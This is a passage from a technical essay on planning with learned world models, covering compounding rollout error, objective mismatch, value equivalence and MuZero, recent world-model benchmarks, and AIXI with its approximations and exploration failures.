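| 1% | 99% | 50% |
| 2% | 198% | 66% |

No general bound in terms of D can be lower than Lobel and Parr's. In their worst case, the true environment gives a reward of 1 at every step, while each step in the model has a chance D of leading to a state that gives no reward and can never be left. As in the proof that followed the seven conditions, the error counts twice when the system uses the model to choose a policy.

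Adding up KL divergences can give a much tighter bound than tracking the overlap. If the divergence at each step is 0.001 nats, the total variation distance at each step is at most 2.2%. Over 100 steps, tracking the overlap shows only that the total variation distance between the joint distributions is at most 90%, while adding up the divergences shows that it is at most 22%.

### When a model is fed its own predictions

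When a system plans, it has not yet seen the observations that its later forecasts should depend on, so it uses its own predictions in their place. Engineers call the resulting sequence of predictions a *rollout*. By the chain rule, drawing each observation from a forecast that depends on the ones already drawn is equivalent to drawing the whole sequence from the joint forecast. In practice, though, people tend to distrust long rollouts.

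*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) offers an explanation. (Reinforcement learning is learning to act from rewards, and the model-based kind also learns to predict the environment.) The guarantees assume a small total variation distance at each step, which a system can achieve by minimising log loss on enough suitable data. But many systems predict a single next state and minimise the squared distance between it and the actual state. A small squared distance does not imply a small total variation distance. Suppose a ball hits a peg and falls to the left or the right with equal probability. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the midpoint, but the ball can never be there because the peg is in the way.

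When a model predicts an impossible state, it takes that state as input for the next step, although it was never trained on such states. Jiang cites a 2017 study by Erik Talvitie in which models of raw images easily generated configurations that the real system could never produce, and their errors often grew rapidly afterwards. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) divides the error in predicted reward at each step into a part that comes from the model's wrong response to the true state and a part that comes from applying the model to a state that has already drifted from the true one.

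Squared error is a reasonable training objective when similar states have similar values. For example, misjudging a cart's position by a millimetre makes little difference to how well it can be steered. Jiang shows that if the values of two states differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them, predicting a state close to the true one causes only a small value error at each step. This condition fails where a small difference in state decides the outcome, as when a ball stops just short of the hole.

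Planners also limit compounding error by keeping rollouts short. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites this error as the reason some methods use rollouts of fewer than ten steps. Many control systems plan several steps ahead, take only the first action, observe the result and plan again. Each real observation replaces a predicted one, so the error cannot build up from one plan to the next. But a short rollout can miss delayed effects of the first action, and planning again cannot undo an action already taken.

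A system can also correct an old plan instead of making a new one. *Revision, Not Restart* (2026) tests this with robot models that predict images along with actions. In one case, the model had predicted that the robot would touch an object by a certain step. The camera then showed that the arm was still approaching, and the revised plan put the contact later. Revising plans raised average success by 8.2 percentage points on one set of tasks and 4.9 on another, compared with the same model planning from scratch. For several of the tasks, the margin of error on the gain includes zero.

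### Better likelihood and worse control

In planning, a *world model* predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. Researchers also use the term for models that learn only from passive observation, such as video (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). A model that only continues a video has no input for an action, so it cannot by itself compare the results of different actions.

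World models usually learn by predicting one step ahead. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested whether models that do this better also lead to better control, and coined the term *objective mismatch* for the difference between the aims of prediction and control. They used two standard simulated tasks: cartpole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, and half cheetah, which involves making a two-legged figure run. They trained 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models with PETS, a method in which neural networks forecast a probability distribution for the next state and a planner tries out many action sequences in the model. They then compared each model's log-likelihood (log loss with the sign reversed) with the planner's average reward over ten trials using that model. The table gives the correlations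 for three kinds of test data.

| Test data | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by an expert controller | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs by PETS itself | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| The whole range of states and actions | −0.06 | 0.19 |

The cartpole column fits the theory fairly well. The regret bound concerns the states that the compared plans would reach, and the correlation disappears when the test gives equal weight to states that a good controller never visits. The half-cheetah column does not show this pattern. Lambert and colleagues connect the low figure for expert data with some trials in which the controller failed early and could not recover, which splits the rewards into two groups.

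They also searched deliberately for an accurate model that leads to bad control. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 out of a possible 180. They then adjusted only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward as far as they could without making the likelihood worse. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. The new plan looked much like the old one except for a spike in the action at one moment. This shows that accurate models that control badly can exist close to good ones, although ordinary training does not search for them.

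However, planners search for action sequences with high predicted reward, so a single error that inflates the predicted reward can lead them to choose a bad sequence. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list this exploitation of model errors among the main causes of poor policies.

Lambert and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they gave more weight in training to data close to the path of an expert controller. This helped when data were scarce, but models that learned only from data very close to the path did worse, because the planner's actions strayed from that path. The method also requires a good solution before training begins. Second, they tested each model on complete runs instead of isolated steps drawn at random. The models' test scores then correlated slightly better with reward, as one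 might expect, since a planner chooses between whole sequences.

### Modelling only what affects the value of a plan

A more radical proposal is to drop accurate prediction as the aim. An exact form of the simulation lemma, which Jiang gives, makes the reason clear. For any policy, if the model has the right rewards,

$$\hat V - V \;=\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{s'} \left( \hat P(s') - P(s') \right) \hat V(s') \right] .$$

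Here V is the policy's true value from the starting state, P is the true probability of each next state s′, and hats mark the model's versions. The expectation is over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes in the true environment, with less weight on later ones. An error in the probabilities matters only if it changes the average value of the next state.

Suppose a door leads to a red room 90% of the time and to a blue room otherwise, and both rooms are worth 1. A model that reverses the two probabilities has a KL divergence of 1.76 nats, which is far too large for the square-root bound to guarantee anything. But the model still gives the door the correct value of 1.

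Christopher Grimm and colleagues turned this observation into a principle in 2020, in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They call a model *value equivalent* to an environment if both give the same expected reward plus expected next value for every policy and value function in chosen sets. A small model may meet this condition even in an environment far too complex for it to predict in full. MuZero, a system that DeepMind published in the same period, takes a similar approach. It learned chess, Go, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. Its model predicts rewards, values and good moves, but it isn't trained to reproduce the next board or screen. In their survey, Wei and colleagues found that value equivalence was the most common approach among 46 papers that propose solutions to objective mismatch.

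The reversed model can lead to a worse choice when the goal changes. If the red room is still worth 1 but the blue room is now worth nothing, the door's true value is 0.9, but the reversed model's estimate is 0.1. A system that uses this estimate will choose a certain 0.5 over the door and lose 0.4 in expected value. An accurate joint forecast doesn't need to change with the goal, because the square-root bound covers every utility between 0 and 1. Grimm and colleagues show that fewer models qualify as value equivalent as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model is left, so the principle doesn't help a system that has to be ready for any goal.

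Predicting full states does not guarantee that a model will transfer to a new goal either. Lambert and colleagues took cartpole models trained with the target at the centre of the track and moved the target. Control stayed good for nearby targets but got worse for distant ones, because most of the training data came from around the centre. The environment can also change. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that objective mismatch is often tolerable for a single fixed task, but that a system in a changing environment needs to solve it.

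Training such a model is a further problem. One common method replays a recorded sequence of actions inside the model and compares the predicted rewards with the real ones. Jiang gives a two-step example in which this "MuZero loss" is lower for a wrong model than for the true one, even with unlimited data. In the true model, the first step leads to state A or state C with equal probability. In A, the action "left" earns 1 and "right" earns 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. A system that observes its state before acting can always earn 1. In the wrong model, the first step always leads to a state B, where both actions earn 1/2. If the recorded actions are random, half of the real rewards are 1 and half are 0. The wrong model always predicts 1/2, so its average squared error is 1/4. The true model draws A or C at random, so its prediction matches the real reward only half the time, and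 its average squared error is 1/2. A system planning with the wrong model would calculate that no policy can earn more than 1/2.

These forecasts also leave out the history. The loss compares rewards after a fixed sequence of actions and ignores the states in between, so it does not measure what a plan gains by responding to those states. In environments without randomness, the true model does achieve the lowest loss, but Jiang proves that the amount of data needed to rule out a wrong model can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions, there are about a billion sequences of 30 steps. MuZero succeeded in games with little or no randomness in their rules, and its full training method includes more than the loss Jiang analyses.

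A system can also predict the value of each option directly, without a rollout. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares the guarantees for the two approaches. If a system simulates H steps and then evaluates the result, its regret is at most 2(Hε + δ), where ε is the simulation error per step and δ is the evaluation error. With 50 steps, a simulation error of 0.01 and perfect evaluation, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. For a direct predictor whose estimates are all within 0.1 of the truth, the bound is 0.2. However, the comparison does not show that it is easy to predict values that accurately over a long horizon, and the direct predictor's estimates become obsolete when the reward changes.

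### World-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Many recent world models generate video. *World-in-World* (2025) tests such models by letting agents plan with them in four simulated environments and measuring how often the agents complete their tasks. How closely the video followed the chosen actions mattered more for success than its visual quality. Further training on records of actions and their results helped more than starting from a better video generator. Giving the planner more computation when making decisions also improved results substantially.

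Some models now predict success rates well. *ProWorld* (2026) compares how often robot policies succeed inside a world model with how often they succeed in reality, over 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation was 0.95 for ProWorld, 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 0.33 for Ctrl-World. Twelve combinations is a small sample, and ProWorld still overestimated the success rates of poor policies. On the line that best fits its results, a policy that always fails in reality succeeds about 11% of the time in the model.

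ProWorld's test involves a few existing policies. Choosing among candidate actions for a particular situation is harder, because the candidates may differ only slightly. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) examines 336 combinations of a task and a model that predicts from images. For each, it compares the predicted scores of 30 short action sequences with the scores calculated from their real outcomes. The median rank correlation between the two was 0.53, and in 29% of the combinations it was below 0.3.

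About half of the squared error in these predictions raised or lowered the predicted cost of all 30 sequences alike, so it did not affect which one looked best. Removing this half would make a model much more accurate without changing any of its choices. The other half did affect the choices. Averaging the candidates, which ignores the model's ranking, left the object a median of 2.1 cm from its target, compared with 2.7 cm for the sequence that the model ranked best. The analysis of rankings came after the main results were known, so it is better evidence about why these planners failed than about how often other planners will fail.

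It may be possible to tell in advance where a model is good enough for planning. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) studies models that predict an internal summary of the next image instead of the image itself. It calculates a "plannable range" for each task without running the planner in the environment. For eight additional tasks, the paper predicts a success rate of at least 95% where the range is positive and at most 30% where the range is zero. Seven of the eight predictions were correct.

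## AIXI: a universal predictor joined to a search over actions

The world models above each learn one kind of environment, and their planners try only a small sample of the possible action sequences. AIXI's predictor instead averages over every environment that a program can compute, and its search considers every possible future up to the horizon. No computer can run AIXI, so *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) treats it as a definition of optimal behaviour rather than as an algorithm.

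### The universal mixture and its convergence

Suppose a probability distribution μ generates a sequence of observations x₁, x₂ and so on. The predictor does not know μ, but it has a list of candidate distributions ν, each with a starting weight w_ν. The mixture, which Hutter writes as ξ (the Greek letter xi), gives the first n observations the probability

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \, \nu(x_{1:n}) .$$

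Dividing this by the mixture's probability for the first n − 1 observations gives its forecast of the nth. The result is the same as updating the weights with Bayes' rule, as in Legg's example of the three coins. In the universal mixture, w_ν is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. (Besides every computable distribution, the list has to include candidates whose probabilities add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output and no general method can weed them out.)

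The convergence proof is short. The mixture contains μ with some weight w, and its other terms are never negative, so it gives every sequence at least w times the probability that μ does. Its log loss on any sequence therefore exceeds that of μ by at most ln(1/w) nats, however long the sequence is. The expected value of this excess is the KL divergence between the two joint forecasts, which the chain rule splits into a sum over single steps. At each step, the squared differences between the two forecasts add up to no more than their divergence. Hence

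$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{x} \big( \mu(x \mid x_{<t}) - \xi(x \mid x_{<t}) \big)^2 \right] \;\le\; \ln \frac{1}{w} \;=\; K(\mu) \ln 2 .$$

With only two possible observations, both contribute equally to the inner sum, and counting just one of them gives Solomonoff's bound.

Because the total error over an infinite sequence is finite, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. For a binary sequence from a 100-bit program, the expected number of the mixture's forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. The theorem does not limit when these errors happen, so a large one can still come late.

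The theorem assumes that each step has a finite set of possible observations and that μ is on the list. Hutter relaxes the second condition. If μ is missing but the list contains a distribution whose divergence from μ never exceeds c nats over the whole sequence, the bound rises only to ln(1/w) + c, where w is now the weight of that distribution. Veness and colleagues add that if the divergence keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of steps, the average error still goes to zero. This is not guaranteed if the divergence grows in proportion to the number of steps.

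Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, points out that prior knowledge can be included by presenting it as the first observation. The bound then depends on the length of the shortest program for μ that can use this knowledge, which may be far shorter than a program without it.

### The loss bound for a system that only watches

If a sequence has no randomness, a system that always guesses the next observation that is most probable under the mixture makes at most K(μ) wrong guesses, even if the sequence never ends. For a 100-bit program, that is at most 100 wrong guesses. Whenever the system guesses wrong, the mixture gave the actual observation a probability of at most 1/2, which is a log loss of at least one bit. The mixture's total log loss is at most K(μ) bits, because μ itself has none.

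The general result covers random sequences and any loss between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and the next observation. Let L be the expected total loss of a system that knows μ and always takes the action with the lowest expected loss. A system that uses the mixture in place of μ has an expected total loss of at most

$$L + B + \sqrt{4LB + B^2} , \qquad B = \ln \frac{1}{w} .$$

For a 100-bit program, B is about 69. If L is 10,000, the extra loss is at most 1,736, or 17%. If L is a million, it is at most 16,721, or 1.7%. The earlier bound on average regret depends on the number of decisions, whereas this one depends on the loss that even a perfectly informed system would incur, so it is much tighter when that loss is small. Over a million decisions in which the informed system loses nothing, the earlier bound allows a total regret of about 11,800, and this one allows 139. Hutter also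 shows that no other predictor can have a significantly lower bound in general.

These results require that the actions leave the sequence alone.

### Maximising over actions and averaging over observations

When actions affect observations, each environment gives the probability of the observations conditional on the actions, μ(x₁…xₙ | a₁…aₙ), where an action cannot affect earlier observations. The mixture is again a weighted sum, now over these environments. The actions, which Hutter calls "pure spectators", appear in every term only as conditions, so the convergence proof is almost unchanged.

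To find the best action in a known environment, one can start from the last step before the horizon. For each possible history up to that point, the best action is the one with the highest expected reward. The value of that history is the expected reward of this action. One step earlier, each action leads to one of several histories whose values are now available, so its value is the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the history that follows. Working backwards to the present step t gives

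$$a_t \;=\; \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \; \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{x_{t+1}} \cdots \; \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \; (r_t + \dots + r_m) \; \mu(x_t \dots x_m \mid h, a_t \dots a_m) ,$$

where h is the history so far, m is the last step that counts and r is the reward at each step. The order of the operations matters. The maximum over a later action stands inside the sum over earlier observations because the system will have seen those observations by the time it chooses.

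AIXI is the same formula with the universal mixture ξ in place of μ, and the name comes from "AIξ". Written out with programs instead of probability distributions, it becomes

$$a_t \;=\; \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \; (r_t + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q \,:\, q(a_1 \dots a_m) = x_1 \dots x_m} 2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

The last sum runs over every program q that prints the observations x₁ to x_m when it receives the actions a₁ to a_m, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. The system has already made the first t − 1 observations, so the sum excludes any program that contradicts them. AIXI therefore learns without a separate learning step. Deterministic programs are enough, because a weighted collection of them can reproduce any computable probabilities.

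The formula needs a reward at every step, but the system does not need to know the rule that assigns it. In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter makes the reward (or loss) part of the observation, so each candidate environment is also a hypothesis about which behaviour brings reward. A player of the coin game who did not know the prize rule would learn to predict the dollar after a correct guess in the same way they learn to predict the number of heads. Hutter's practical reason for having the reward come from outside is that people will be part of the system's environment and will want to dictate what counts as good.

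### The value of looking first

An example with two doors shows how information acquires value. A reward of 1 is behind the left or the right door, with equal probability. The system has two steps and may open one door, which ends the game. In the first step it may instead look behind the doors, which reduces its total reward by 0.1.

The mixture contains two environments, each with a weight of 1/2. Opening either door at once is worth

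$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 \;=\; 0.5 .$$

If the system looks first, the observation raises the weight of one environment to 1 and lowers that of the other to 0. The second action can then depend on what the system saw, so looking is worth

$$\tfrac12 \left( -0.1 + \max\{1, 0\} \right) + \tfrac12 \left( -0.1 + \max\{0, 1\} \right) \;=\; 0.9 .$$

The system looks first, although the formula contains no bonus for curiosity. The benefit comes entirely from the order of the maximum and the average. A system that had to choose both actions in advance would get only 0.4 from looking and then opening the left door. Looking is better whenever its penalty is less than 0.5.

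It also requires a horizon of at least two steps. With a one-step horizon, looking is worth −0.1 and the system would open a door immediately.

Veness and colleagues use a harder version of this example, the Tiger problem, in which observations are unreliable. One door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. Listening has a reward of −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −45, and acting on a single report raises this only to −6.5. After two reports that agree, the chance of avoiding the tiger is 97%, and the expected reward for opening is 6.7. If a new game starts after each opening, the best policy is to listen until the tiger has been reported behind one door two more times than behind the other, then open the door with fewer reports. This policy earns an average reward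 of about 1.08 per step, including the penalty for listening.

The horizon is the main free choice in AIXI. Besides a sharp cut-off and a constant discount factor, Hutter considers weights on future rewards that fall off more slowly, so the horizon grows with the system's age. He compares this with people, who at age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead.

### The cost of search

The formula above fails the third condition of the argument from prediction to action, because finding the best action takes too much computation for all but the shortest plans. With 10 actions and 10 possible observations, each step multiplies the number of branches by 100, so five steps give 10 billion branches. A computer that handles a billion branches per second would finish these in ten seconds, but it would need about 3,000 years for ten steps.

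Part of this computation can be avoided. In *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) assume that the system has a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state with its reward. Their method simulates each action C times from the current state, then does the same from each resulting state, and so on to a depth of H steps. It then works backwards through this sampled tree to choose an action.

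The number C does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite. A small sample may describe the distribution of next states very badly, but it still gives a good estimate of their average value, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people surveyed and hardly at all on the size of the country.

The computation still grows exponentially with the horizon. With k actions, the tree grows to about (kC)ᴴ simulated steps, and the guarantee holds only when C and H are both large. For two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted loss of 10% of the highest possible value, the paper's formulas give roughly 10⁸⁷⁰ steps. Sampling less at greater depths reduces this number to its square root, which is still too many steps to run.

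Kearns and colleagues also prove that every method needs exponential computing time in some environments. Suppose a system chooses left or right at each of H steps and ends in one of 2ᴴ final states, only one of which brings a reward. Even an exact simulator of an environment without chance shows only what happens in the states that the system checks. With 30 steps, the system has to check about half a billion final states on average to find the reward. This resembles Legg's problem of the one good button among a million, except that here the system can predict the result of every action but lacks the computing time to try them all.

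A chess player who knows the rules can predict exactly how each move will change the board, but choosing a good move is still hard. If each position offers 30 moves, then ten moves by each side can unfold in more than 10²⁹ ways. Hutter observes that unlimited computation would make optimal chess trivial, but not driving a car, because even stating the driving problem precisely is a challenge. AIXI is his attempt to state the general problem, setting aside how much computation it would take to solve.

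Kearns and colleagues mention that the search can estimate the value of the last positions in the tree instead of simulating further, which turns part of the search back into prediction.

### AIXItl, a version with a time limit

AIXI is *incomputable*. A program can produce a series of provisional actions that eventually settles on the right one, but there is no way to tell when it has settled. Replacing the mixture with a time-limited version works for pure prediction, but Hutter reports that it fails for a system that acts.

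His alternative, AIXItl, searches over policies instead of futures. It considers every program of at most l bits that takes at most t units of time per step. At each step, each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected future reward under the universal mixture. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

A bad program could be selected because it overestimates its own expected reward, so AIXItl admits only programs that provably never do so. Before the first step, it generates all strings up to a certain length, checks which are valid proofs of this property, and keeps the programs they cover.

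Each step takes time on the order of t × 2ˡ, and the preparation takes time exponential in the length of the proofs. If each program takes a microsecond and l is 100 bits (about the length of a 12-letter word), choosing a single action could take 40 million billion years. Hutter calls AIXItl only a first step, and he expects that removing the factor 2ˡ without giving up generality will be very difficult.

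The claim that AIXItl is at least as good as any other system within the same limits is also narrow. The comparison uses only programs' provable ratings of themselves, so it excludes any program that acts well but has no short proof of its worth.

### MC-AIXI-CTW, a version that runs

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, which they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It keeps AIXI's division into a mixture and a search but replaces each with something that needs much less computation.

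The predictor reads the history as a string of bits and averages over *prediction suffix trees*, which forecast the next bit from the last few. For example, one tree distinguishes three cases: the last bit was 1, the last two were 10, or the last two were 00. If a case has been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones in the past, the tree gives a one the probability (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so three ones and no zeros give 7/8. Larger trees start with less weight, much as longer programs do in the universal mixture. The example tree has a five-bit code if the system allows trees up to three bits deep, so it starts with a weight of 1/32.

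Averaging directly over all trees of depth d would take time on the order of 2 to the power 2ᵈ. *Context tree weighting*, the CTW in the name, is a data compression method that calculates exactly the same average in time proportional to d. Veness and colleagues adapted it to use actions as context without predicting them. In their experiments, the maximum depth of the trees ranged from 32 to 96 bits of history.

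The search is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search* (the MC). The system imagines one possible future at a time, drawing each observation from the predictor, and records the average reward that followed each action. In choosing which action to imagine next, it adds a bonus to this average (scaled to lie between 0 and 1):

$$c \sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}} ,$$

where T is the number of simulations that have passed through this history, T_a is the number that then took action a, and c is a constant. Promising actions and neglected ones therefore get most of the simulations. Where the recorded tree ends, the system imagines random actions up to the horizon. With unlimited simulations, the estimates converge to those of the full formula. The predictor also updates on the imagined observations, which allows the search to recognise the value of looking first.

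Veness and colleagues let the system practise each game without telling it the rules, then measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. The table compares the system with a simpler search that uses the same predictor and the same number of simulations, but tries each first action and then continues at random.

| Game | Tree search | Simpler search | Practice steps | Seconds per action (tree search) |
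|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells in a row | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 0.59 | 500,000 | 4.1 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 | 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 |

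Several of these scores are about as high as possible. The Tiger score matches the best policy's 1.08, allowing for luck. In three-card Kuhn poker, the best possible average against a perfect opponent is 1/18, or 0.056. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent moves at random, and the fastest possible win, in three moves, earns 0.67 per step.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a greedy choice and a plan. The opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with rock. When the opponent is about to play at random, every action has the same expected reward on that step. The best policy is still to play scissors then, because losing to rock sets up a certain win with paper in the next round. This policy earns an average of 0.25 per step, which the tree search achieved. A player who chooses at random except for playing paper after each loss to rock would average 0.10.

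The simpler search did about as well in most of the games. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their choice of tests, in which an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead. The clear exception was Extended Tiger, where the simpler search scored −0.97, close to the −1 per step that a system would get by always listening. In this game, the system starts on a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up before it can open a door. Listening helps only if the right sequence of actions follows, and random continuations rarely contain that sequence.

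The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The system could sense only nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, and food it could see or smell. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score improved with more practice and with more simulations per move.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) cites these games as evidence that AIXI can learn from scratch, without being told the rules. But the approximation had more help than this suggests. Veness and colleagues chose the depth of the trees and the horizon separately for each game, and the horizons were only 2 to 12 steps. They also made the system take random actions during practice, nearly always at first and less often later. In the two-door example, the formula itself leads to exploration,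 but only when the benefits arrive within the horizon, and the horizons the computer could handle were too short to rely on this. The system also had a lot of practice, including half a million moves of tic-tac-toe.

The predictor is also much narrower than the universal mixture. It works badly when the next observation depends on something that the most recent bits do not reveal, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. One remedy they proposed was to let the trees test general statements about the history instead of single bits. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) develops this idea with statements in formal logic, which makes it easier to give the system background knowledge. MuZero also joined a learned model to Monte Carlo tree search, but its model was a neural network instead of a mixture. Other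 successors to AIXI also predict their own actions, which raises the problem of predictors that are part of what they predict.

### The conjecture of universal optimality

In 2000, Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be *universally optimal*, and in his later summary he stated this as a conjecture ("we risk the conjecture"). He calls a system *universal* if it does not depend on any particular environment and can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. A universal system is universally optimal if no program can solve or learn significantly faster, measured in interaction steps rather than computing time.

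The mixture converges to the true environment, and the formula is optimal when it uses the true environment. For a system that only predicts, convergence was enough to prove that the extra loss is small. By analogy, Hutter expected a similar result for a system that acts, and he supported this by working through several classes of problem, including games, function minimisation and learning from examples.

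Veness and colleagues prove a result for environments with fixed rules, where the next observation depends only on a limited number of recent steps and the system can always return to any earlier situation. If the system uses a mixture over a list of such environments, its average reward comes as close as one likes to the best possible average, given a long enough lifetime. Requiring that the system can always return excludes irreversible mistakes, such as going through a door that never opens again.

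Hutter also identified two gaps in the general argument. First, the mixture is provably accurate over a stretch of future steps only when the history is much longer than that stretch, which is never true of a system that plans for its whole life from the start. Second, convergence holds only along the history that occurs, but the formula compares all the actions the system could take. The second gap makes the conjecture false in its general form, because a system may never try the actions about which its forecasts are wrong.

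## Predicting the results of actions never tried

A system mostly learns what an action does by taking it. If its first forecasts make an action look bad, it avoids the action and never makes the observations that would correct those forecasts.

### Accurate forecasts and a bad choice

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. Arm A pays 0.5 every round. Arm B pays either 0.9 every round or nothing, and the system initially assigns a 10% probability to B paying 0.9. A single pull of B would reveal which is true.

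If the system plans over m rounds, always pulling A earns 0.5m. The alternative is to try B first, stay with it if it pays and otherwise switch to A, which has an expected total of

$$0.1 \times 0.9\,m \;+\; 0.9 \times 0.5\,(m-1) \;=\; 0.54\,m - 0.45 .$$

| Rounds in the plan | Always A | Try B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 5.49 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 6.03 |
| 100 | 50 | 53.55 |

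A system that looks 11 rounds ahead or fewer pulls A. It faces the same calculation in the next round, so it never tries B. If B is the good kind, the system earns 0.4 less every round than it would by pulling B, or 400 less over a thousand rounds. Yet its forecasts of what it observes are perfect, with a log loss of zero, because it is certain that A will pay 0.5 and A does. Its mistake is to forecast that B would pay 0.09 on average, when B would pay 0.9. Pulling A cannot correct this, because A pays the same whichever kind B is.

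The example illustrates the difference between *on-policy* forecasts, which concern the actions a system takes, and *off-policy* forecasts, which concern the actions it could take but does not. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that on-policy forecasts become accurate for any system that predicts with a mixture containing the true environment. Let the *value* of a policy be its expected discounted future reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1. Write V_μ for the value in the true environment μ and V_ξ for the value that the mixture ξ predicts. If the system follows a policy π, and h is its history after t steps, then with probability 1

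$$V_{\xi}^{\pi}(h) - V_{\mu}^{\pi}(h) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty .$$

As in the convergence proof for sequences, the mixture assigns every event at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. The total variation distance between the mixture's forecast of the whole remaining future and the true probabilities therefore shrinks to zero. The error in the predicted value is at most this distance, so it also shrinks to zero.

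The theorem covers the whole remaining future, so in the long run it removes Hutter's worry that the mixture might be accurate only over short stretches. But it applies only to the policy that produced the history. The system learns the value of its own policy, even though a different policy may be far better.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

A system that plans over 12 rounds or more tries B at once, but only because a single pull settles the question for good. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which the question stays open. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The system assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming, 1/4 to it being the first step, and smaller probabilities to later steps. It discounts rewards by a factor of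 0.9 per step.

At the start, trying the second action once has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But suppose the system tries it at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that the action will never give a reward is now 102/103, and another try has a value of at most 0.455. The system therefore never tries it again, even if the action starts to give rewards at step 200.

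In 2010, Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI, too, can permanently follow a policy that is worse than the best available. A system is *asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position. Orseau showed that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal for the class of all computable environments, whatever positive starting weights it uses.

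Leike gives a short proof using an environment in which staying put gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Leaving starts a detour that gives no reward and returns the system to where it began. The detour is so long that hardly any of the discounted reward is left when it ends, and the later the system leaves, the less is left.

Suppose AIXI took the detour infinitely often. Its true value at each departure would then approach zero, and by on-policy convergence so would its own estimate. But AIXI follows the policy with the highest estimate, and the estimate for always staying is at least w/2, where w is the starting weight of this environment. (The environment is deterministic, so its weight never falls while it is the true one.) AIXI's estimate is therefore always at least w/2 and cannot approach zero, so AIXI can take the detour only finitely many times.

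A second environment is identical up to that point, but leaving later on brings a reward of 1 forever. AIXI has the same history in both environments, so it makes the same choices. It stays put and gets 1/2 at every step when it could have had 1. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

A longer horizon does not help, because the detour in the proof grows with it. The result is still compatible with AIXI being, by definition, the best policy on average over its mixture. If the second environment has a very small starting weight, ignoring it reduces the average reward only slightly. The theorem rules out a guarantee for each environment separately, and Hutter's conjecture of universal optimality required one.

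### Priors that lock in a policy

The starting weights, or *prior*, of the universal mixture depend on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the language raises the bound on the total error by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI.

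Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. Take any universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π, however foolish. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the system follows π, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. Then combine the two:

$$\xi' \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

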